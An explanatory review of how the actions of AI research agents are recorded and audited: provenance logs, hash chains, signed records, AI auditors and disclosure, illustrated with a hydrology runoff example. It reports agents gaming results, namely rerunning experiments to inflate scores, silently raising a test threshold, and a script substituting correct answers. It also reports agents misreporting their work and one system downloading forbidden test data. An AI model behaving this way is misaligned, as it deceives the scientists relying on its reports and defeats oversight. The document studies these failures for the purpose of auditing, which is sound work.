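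An auditor can sometimes tell which agent wrote a passage without a log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. In reports written jointly by four to six agents, an auditor with the key to these patterns could attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. The laboratory has to set this up in advance, and the patterns don't show which files an agent read or changed.

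### Linking claims to evidence

PROV-AGENT and AgentTrails both start from the agent's actions. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that a scientist usually starts from a result or a sentence in a paper and wants to know what supports it. They propose giving a permanent identifier to every scientific claim and every important artefact, meaning a file or other product of the research such as a table, plan or draft.

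Suppose an agent writes that a new method raises accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain. In an ordinary trace, the claim is in a model reply and the measurement is in the output of an earlier tool call. Under the proposal, the claim is a separate record that points to the exact row and value in the experiment log. A checking program compares the two numbers and marks the claim "unsupported". A reviewer can then list all unsupported claims without reading thousands of log entries.

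Yin and colleagues record four relations separately: what an artefact came from, what evidence supports it, who or what evaluated it, and which human instructions changed the work. A general link between two files would not distinguish these, since a sentence may come from an earlier draft without being supported by the data. The log also keeps rejected candidates and later corrections, so a claim that turns out to be wrong remains visible alongside the new verdict.

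The proposal is a design with worked examples, and the team has not measured whether it helps reviewers find more mistakes. Its benefit depends on what a claim points to. If a claim of 884 millimetres points to the third script's output, the verdict would be "supported" because the numbers match. Only a check against the gauge's complete record would reveal the missing winter.

### Packaging a run for others

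A provenance graph is of little use to an outsider who can't open the files it describes. RO-Crate, a common way to package research data, is a folder with one metadata file that describes the contents and how they relate, in a form that both people and programs can read. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) extends it to cover runs of scientific software.

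Their extension, Workflow Run RO-Crate, can hold both the plan and what actually happened. The plan lists the steps and the software they need. The account of the run gives the actual settings, inputs, outputs and times, and whether it succeeded. Scientists can choose among three levels of detail:

| Format | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | One or more programs that contributed to a result, with or without a formal plan |
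| Workflow Run Crate | A planned workflow as a whole, with its inputs and outputs |
| Provenance Run Crate | A planned workflow and each step inside it |

Process Run Crate probably suits most free-form agents, because they decide each step as they go. In Leo and colleagues' example, a person takes the first ten lines of a file with one program and sorts them with another. Nobody wrote a workflow, but the package connects the two actions because the output of the first is the input of the second. A curated system like ESFlow, which writes its workflow before running it, could use the more detailed formats.

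Six workflow systems supported the extension when the paper appeared. Leo and colleagues kept the required information to a minimum because an earlier format, CWLProv, had required a lot of detail and only one system had adopted it. *ProvCards* (2026) notes that scripts, databases and outside services still keep records in different formats and at different levels of detail. Someone has to combine these records before the package can contain the whole history of a result.

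*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) presents a research program that exports selected parts of an agent's saved session as a package others can import. Users don't have to turn the session into a finished paper first.

### Detecting later changes

Anyone who relies on a record needs to know whether somebody has altered it, and an agent with access to its own log could do so by accident. A *hash chain* makes changes detectable. A cryptographic hash is a kind of checksum for which it is impractical to find different data with the same code. For each log entry e_i, the software computes

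h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

where H is the hash function and h_(i−1) is the previous entry's hash. Suppose entry 1 is the second script's crash, entry 2 is the new line that drops blank days, and entry 3 is the result of 884. If someone later deletes the line from entry 2, its recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. Replacing that hash breaks the match at entry 3, since h_3 depends on h_2.

Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log can still change an entry and recompute every hash after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions and lets operators guard against this by copying the latest hash to outside storage, where entries can be added but not changed. A rewritten chain would no longer match the copied hash. The system's verification program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

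A digital signature adds evidence of who made the record. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This works only if the agent can't read the secret key; otherwise it could sign false entries. The safest arrangement is for a separate program to sign the entries and write them to storage that the agent has no permission to change.

Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and produces signed, hash-chained records. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, including the checks, which is short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to reply.

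These methods show that a record has not changed since the software wrote it, but not that it was complete or true when written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28. If the harness never logs a deletion, its signed entries are the same as if the deletion had not happened, so checking them cannot reveal it.

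*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its system does not aim to provide completeness. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the services that an agent contacts sign receipts for its actions, which gives evidence from outside the harness. But an empty set of receipts could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted somewhere that issues no receipts. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt.

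The hydrologist could check the agent's log against records the agent doesn't control, such as the river archive's list of downloads or the supercomputer's list of jobs. This would help show whether the log was complete, but not whether the calculated runoff was correct.

### What current agent software records

According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, the "Robot Scientist" systems that studied yeast genetics in the 2000s logged their hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form. Agents built on language models often record less of this information.

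Nian and colleagues compared existing tools and research proposals against five requirements: recoverable actions, coverage of the whole run, enough information to check whether rules were followed, identifiable responsibility, and protection from alteration. None met all five, and only two offered cryptographic protection or another way to detect tampering. The tools and proposals rarely recorded retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents as separate stages.

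Nian and colleagues also cite an automatic scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accepted input from the model without checking it. These findings do not directly measure how well the projects keep records, and an automatic scanner can raise false alarms. They argue that software with such gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The comparison of tools is better evidence of what is missing.

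### Volume and confidential data

Full traces grow quickly, especially when several agents work together. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), two processes writing to the same log at the same time silently lost 9.66% of the records, and eight lost 31.32%. Searches also slowed as the log grew, and one type of query took 676 milliseconds at 50,000 lines. Sending all entries through a single recording program should prevent these losses. Large datasets can stay outside the log, which then needs only their location and checksum.

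Traces can also expose confidential data, such as patient records, unpublished results or passwords, because the harness logs whatever a tool returns. Deleting an entry would protect this data but break the hash chain. The aiAuthZ system avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and computing the chain from hashes of that content. It can later erase the encrypted data while keeping proof of what the system decided and when. Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts content by default, and lets its owner disclose single events to an auditor.

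Neither method removes every risk. Someone can recover a short, predictable value, such as a date of birth, from its plain hash by trying every possibility. Encryption depends on keeping the key safe, and in the Notarized Agents design, an owner who loses the key can never read past receipts again. Researchers who erase or withhold data should say so in the package, because without that data outsiders can follow the analysis but not rerun it.

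### Legal duties

Most scientists have no specific legal duty to log what an agent does, but some projects fall under rules that require it. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An agent that served as a safety component in running a public water supply would be high-risk, but one that calculates runoff for a paper normally would not.

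The Act originally applied these duties to such uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027, so an organisation with a high-risk system needs to check which date is in force. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory's own research agent could qualify, but a commercial coding agent probably would not, since its maker also sells it for other work. Even without the exemption, the commercial agent would need Article 12 logs only if it were put to a high-risk use.

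The US Food and Drug Administration's rule 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that the agency requires, including many from clinical trials. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that show when operators create, change or delete records, and changes must not hide earlier entries. The rule dates from 1997 and does not mention AI agents. A laboratory that lets an agent edit trial records should make sure that the audit trail captures those edits and that the agent can't edit the trail.

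## How the record is used to check what an agent did

An audit compares what an agent reported with what the record shows it did. The auditor can be a person, an ordinary program or another agent. Some auditors only read the record, while others also rerun the code.

### An audit of the runoff figure

Suppose the hydrologist's agent has written a short report that gives the basin's mean annual runoff for 1991 to 2020 as 884 millimetres. A colleague audits the report before publication.

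1. Freeze the record. The colleague makes a read-only copy of the trace, scripts, data and report, and notes their checksums, so that nothing can change unnoticed during the audit.
2. List the report's claims. Three matter here: the runoff was 884 millimetres, the mean discharge was 56 cubic metres a second, and both figures cover the whole of 1991 to 2020.
3. Trace each number to a file and to the code that made it. Both numbers are in the output of the third run, and the third script calculated them from the downloaded discharge file.
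4. Rerun that code in a clean environment. On a computer with only the recorded package versions, the script gives 884 again.
5. Compare the steps taken with those planned. The hydrologist had asked for an annual mean, which needs the flow from the whole year. The discharge file has a row for each of the 10,958 days, but the script averaged only 8,768 of them. It had dropped 2,190 blank days, all in winter, and the report doesn't mention this.
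6. Look for discarded runs. The trace contains two earlier runs, and both crashed before they produced a figure. The agent therefore did not pick 884 from several results.
7. Record who accepted the result. The colleague writes down the discrepancy, and the hydrologist decides what to do about it and signs the decision.

Of these checks, only the comparison with the request exposed the problem.

At this point the missing days are a discrepancy and not yet a confirmed error. If the river had flowed at its usual rate under the ice, dropping those days would have changed little. The hydrologist looks up hand measurements from past winters, which put the mean flow on the blank days at 26 cubic metres a second:

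(8,768 × 56 + 2,190 × 26) ÷ 10,958 = 50 cubic metres a second

That confirms the error, and the hydrologist corrects the runoff to 789 millimetres.

### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent's own account can mislead without containing a false statement. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the better of the two achieved 15% of the gain from a recent method developed by humans. When the models struggled, they repeated almost identical training runs, which let random variation raise their scores. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of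 the measures, while Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

Tracing the reported scores to their files would not have exposed this, because the best run did produce its score. An auditor has to look for the other runs. Epoch AI's researchers ended up checking each of the models' results, and Owen and Bye point out that the need for such checks reduces the value of using AI for research.

Agents also differ in whether they report a change. Inguglia (2026), in *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, gave Claude Code and Codex the same written specification for adding 100 simulated signals from colliding black holes to simulated detector noise and then searching for them. A signal counted as found if its signal-to-noise ratio was above 8. The specification did not quite match the computer used. For example, it numbered the signal files from 1, but the files on disk started at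 0. Claude Code corrected three such mismatches without reporting them and finished in 3.4 minutes. Codex stopped at each one, reported it, patched the script and restarted that stage, finishing in 15.9 minutes. Both agents found all 100 signals.

For a second run, Inguglia asked for signals with ratios between 7 and 50. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8 without reporting the change. Because 8 was also the detection threshold, this almost guaranteed a perfect score, which Claude Code got. Codex kept the limit at 7 and scored 99%, missing one signal that came out at 7.97. The Codex result is more informative because the run was meant to test the search near its threshold.

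Inguglia recommends writing such limits as hard constraints and requiring the agent to report every deviation. The test covered one simple analysis, run twice, so it can't show which agent is generally more open about its changes. Inguglia also reconstructed the agents' behaviour partly from their own reports, which may have left out other changes.

### Numbers attached to the wrong result

Gaps between what agents report and what they did seem to be common. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 papers that nine agents had written for a benchmark of open research problems. An AI judge had checked each paper against the agent's files, and 21 passed its integrity criteria. Papers failed the criteria on whether the paper matched the code in 52% of cases, and the criteria for catching results typed straight into the code in 1%. In one typical failure, the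 paper reported 400 rounds of training but the logs showed 320.

The team then checked 211 reported results by hand and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. In 47 of these cases, the number was in the files but belonged to something else. One paper credited its new method with a score that the older comparison method had achieved. Another reported a standard deviation as an average error. The remaining six numbers were not in the files, but the agents may have calculated them without saving them. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are in the files but belong to something else.

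Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a weak check. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results. The team wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the matching value in the file:

score = words in common ÷ (√(words in either) × √(words around the number))

The program then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the original number only if that number's score reaches a fixed minimum and is higher than the scores of all ten. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, which the program matched to a file entry whose label contained the word "entropy". Another reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a setting, so the program did not certify it. The program skips whole numbers, so it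 would check the hydrologist's runoff only if the report gave it as a decimal, such as 883.6.

Of the 85 results the program certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the ones it left out were traceable too, so a missing certificate is a reason for someone to check the result, not evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the traceable results, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. Among results the team had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

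Agents can also record these links while they work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Auditing agents recomputed the headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. However, the studies often misinterpreted their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed.

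### Using a second agent as auditor

The record of a long project can run to millions of lines, far more than a scientist can read. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its code, data and reports after every step. An *audit agent* that takes no part in the research has access to all of this. A scientist can ask it to find the code behind a claim, explain why the system ran an analysis, or run the analysis again.

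To test the audit agent, the team took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did this with five different sets of alterations. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 when the auditor flags every altered claim and nothing else:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged claims that the team had altered, and recall is the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report, which is strong evidence that an auditor needs the record. But each altered claim contradicted the record, which makes it easier to find than a mistake in the research itself. The runoff report, by contrast, agrees with its record on the figure of 884.

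Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the saved records and the audit agent, and found an average of 3.50. The difference is large even for such small groups, but the test didn't separate the benefit of the agent from the benefit of the extra records.

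In the team's own research, the audit agent found that the system had downloaded test data for a protein-prediction task, against its instructions. The team restored the last state saved before the download, tightened the sandbox and repeated the work from there. In a genetics project, a later audit showed that the system had treated genes as related if their names began with the same letters, which compromised that round's conclusion.

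An auditor that has followed the whole conversation may take over the first agent's assumptions. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a verifier that starts with an empty context and can run on a different model. The harness also keeps its scientific software in containers with fixed versions, logs every action, and provides cloud computers powerful enough to run simulations at their published level of detail. Its designers want to prevent three kinds of failure:

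- The agent reads the documentation but does not apply it in the code.
- The agent makes up plausible data when an outside source returns an error.
- The agent switches to a simpler method without reporting it.

More computing power should help with the last of these, because agents often simplify an experiment to fit a small machine, as some did in *Beyond Execution*. The evidence for the harness is three case studies, on an optical component, the cooling of a data centre and the BRCA1 gene. They show that it can work in different fields, but they do not measure the share of mistakes its verifier catches.

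Another system, described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), always uses an auditor from a different model family than the first agent. The auditor reruns each study from its records before the first agent revises the paper. All five runs ended in a paper whose results others can recompute. Fujimura reports every run, which rules out the kind of selection that Epoch AI found.

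### Who proposed, decided and corrected

An audit can also reconstruct who was responsible for each decision. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message between one scientist and a team of agents during three experiments at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The agents operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose where on the sample to measure next. Afterwards, AI models identified the proposals, decisions, findings and corrections in the messages and linked them. A link counted only if at least two of three AI verifiers accepted it.

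Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant. In one case, the agents should have been able to measure points as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent had confirmed this setting, but the scientist noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. Another agent then found and fixed the fault in the code, which an auditor who had checked only the setting would have missed.

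The reconstruction is more reliable for overall patterns than for single events. Luthra and colleagues had a person and two models from another company check samples of the linked events. The person confirmed 62% to 86% of them, and the models confirmed 79% to 94%. The original messages are therefore a better source for finding out who approved a particular action. The three experiments also involved only one scientist at one instrument, so other teams may divide the work differently.

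### Flagged discrepancies and confirmed errors

The largest audit so far covers published economics. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied an AI workflow to 4,452 replication packages (the data and code that accompany published articles) from five leading journals. The workflow repeated the original calculations, compared the results with the published ones and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices.

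A discrepancy could come from a mistake in the article, a newer version of the software, or the workflow misreading a table, so the 78% figure does not show how many articles contain errors. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a test of whether the workflow interprets the code correctly. They are still revising the workflow, and its checks of appendices are less complete than its checks of articles. Matthew Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

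The same caution applies to the workflow's sensitivity tests. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. This doesn't mean the estimate is wrong, because an estimate close to zero can double after a tiny change. The estimate also may not matter to the article's conclusion, since an article may report hundreds of estimates and rely on only a few.

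Confirmed errors are rarer, but they also occur in code whose results can be reproduced. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) cites an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals. The audit found substantive coding errors in 26, although 85% of the articles were reproducible. The errors included duplicate observations and statistical models that differed from those the papers described.

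### Reading, sampling and rerunning

Auditors can't check everything, so they have to choose between methods that find different faults. For the runoff report, the choice would look like this:

| Check | What it would find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the report | Probably nothing, since 884 is plausible | The dropped days |
| Read the code | The line that drops blank days | How many days were blank, and in which season |
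| Check a sample of steps | The dropped days, if the sample includes that step | Any fault outside the sample |
| Rerun the code | That the script really gives 884 | Any mistake that the script repeats |

The agent community in Maier's account founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text of submissions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the text disclosed the limitation. When the referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions instead, and within 15 minutes found a serious fault in each. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

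A guest editor settled disputes that reading could not by turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and running them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. Major criticisms were therefore more likely to overturn a conclusion, but the labels were still a poor guide to which criticisms mattered.

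Checking a random sample of steps saves time but easily misses a single fault. If one of an agent's 200 steps is wrong, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Choosing the steps most likely to do damage works better, such as those that remove data, follow an error message or produce the main result. The line that dropped the winter days belongs to all three groups.

Checking only headline numbers can also give too good an impression of a paper's other numbers. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, the judge rated papers by Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers. The team's program, which checked every suitable number, certified 63% of them in Sol's papers and 14% in Opus's. The program misses many traceable numbers, so 14% is a lower bound. However, it missed them about as often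 for Sol as for the other agents, so these misses are unlikely to explain the gap. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reports its headline numbers more carefully than its other numbers, but they have not confirmed this.

### How AI auditors fail

Auditors miss errors when the evidence is scattered, so even a complete log needs to be organised. Queen and colleagues also planted errors in reports by other research systems. In one report, they removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was still in the record, spread over several experiments.

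False alarms take time to investigate. In Queen and colleagues' study, the audit agent reported a numerical error that did not exist and withdrew the claim after a reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper. A reviewer less sure of the subject might have changed a correct result.

An auditor can also share the author's mistakes. Many of the agents in Maier's account ran on the same model families and had the same blind spots. Using a model from another company only partly helps, because models from different companies made some of the same errors in the ESFlow experiment. Known answers from an outside source, such as the hand measurements of winter flow, do not depend on what either model has learned.

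A well-written report can satisfy a reviewer even if the work is poor. Most of the opposing analyses in the immigration study passed an AI review. According to Maier, all 21 text-only AI judges failed a simple test that used text with its words scrambled.

The verdict also depends on the auditor. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge grade 30 of the benchmark papers with the same criteria. It passed 12 of them, while the original judge had passed 6. Each judge gave nearly the same answers when it repeated its grading, so the difference was not random. An audit report should therefore name the model, its instructions and the files it could open, because a pass rate is hard to interpret without them.

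### Human review

AI review is cheap. The agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Human attention is scarce, and was before agents arrived. A World Bank team used to organise reviews in which colleagues checked each other's code against a checklist. About 15 people took part each quarter, and Singh and colleagues report that finding the time was always difficult.

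The team has since turned its checklists into written instructions that an AI agent follows in the same order each time. In the first phase of the review, the researcher confirms that the folder contains no confidential data. The agent then reads the code and documentation, without running or changing anything, and goes through more than 60 checks. In its report, the agent rates each problem by how much it could affect the research and states whether the agent could fix it alone, would need more information, or should leave the decision to the researcher. In the second phase, the researcher chooses which fixes to allow, and the version-control program Git records every change so that anyone can reverse it.

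This design reserves people's attention for the decisions that need it. For example, the agent would have to let the hydrologist decide how to treat the blank winter days, because that is a question of method. Singh and colleagues tested the review on a small artificial package with three planted errors, and it found all of them. This test demonstrates the review but doesn't measure its accuracy. The agent also can't detect problems that appear only in the data, so it could flag the line that drops blank days but could not count those days.

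Some journals check code themselves. The five journals in Schwartz and colleagues' study publish replication packages with their articles. Singh and colleagues report that reviewers at the American Economic Association recommended only 31 of 404 conditionally accepted manuscripts without asking for changes to the package. Such a check works equally well for code that an agent wrote, but it mainly tests reproducibility.

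### Disclosure and responsibility

The last step of the audit is to record who accepted the result, and this has to be a person. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an agent cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its work, and that the scientists who use it have a duty to oversee it carefully, disclose what it contributed, and answer questions about the research afterwards. Similarly, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has since 2023 not accepted AI tools as authors and has asked authors to disclose how they used them.

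Stating that the authors "used AI" would technically satisfy a disclosure rule but would not help a reader check anything. For the runoff paper, the hydrologist could name the agent and the exact model version, and state that the agent wrote the analysis script. The disclosure could add that a colleague reran the script and compared it with the request, that the audit found 2,190 missing winter days, and that the hydrologist replaced them with estimates based on hand measurements. With a link to the frozen record, a reader who doubts the estimates can repeat the calculation with different ones.

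A scientist who never understood the code will find it harder to meet the duty to answer questions about it, and signing an audit report doesn't change that. Before signing, the hydrologist should at least be able to explain where the data came from, what the script left out and why the winter estimates are reasonable.
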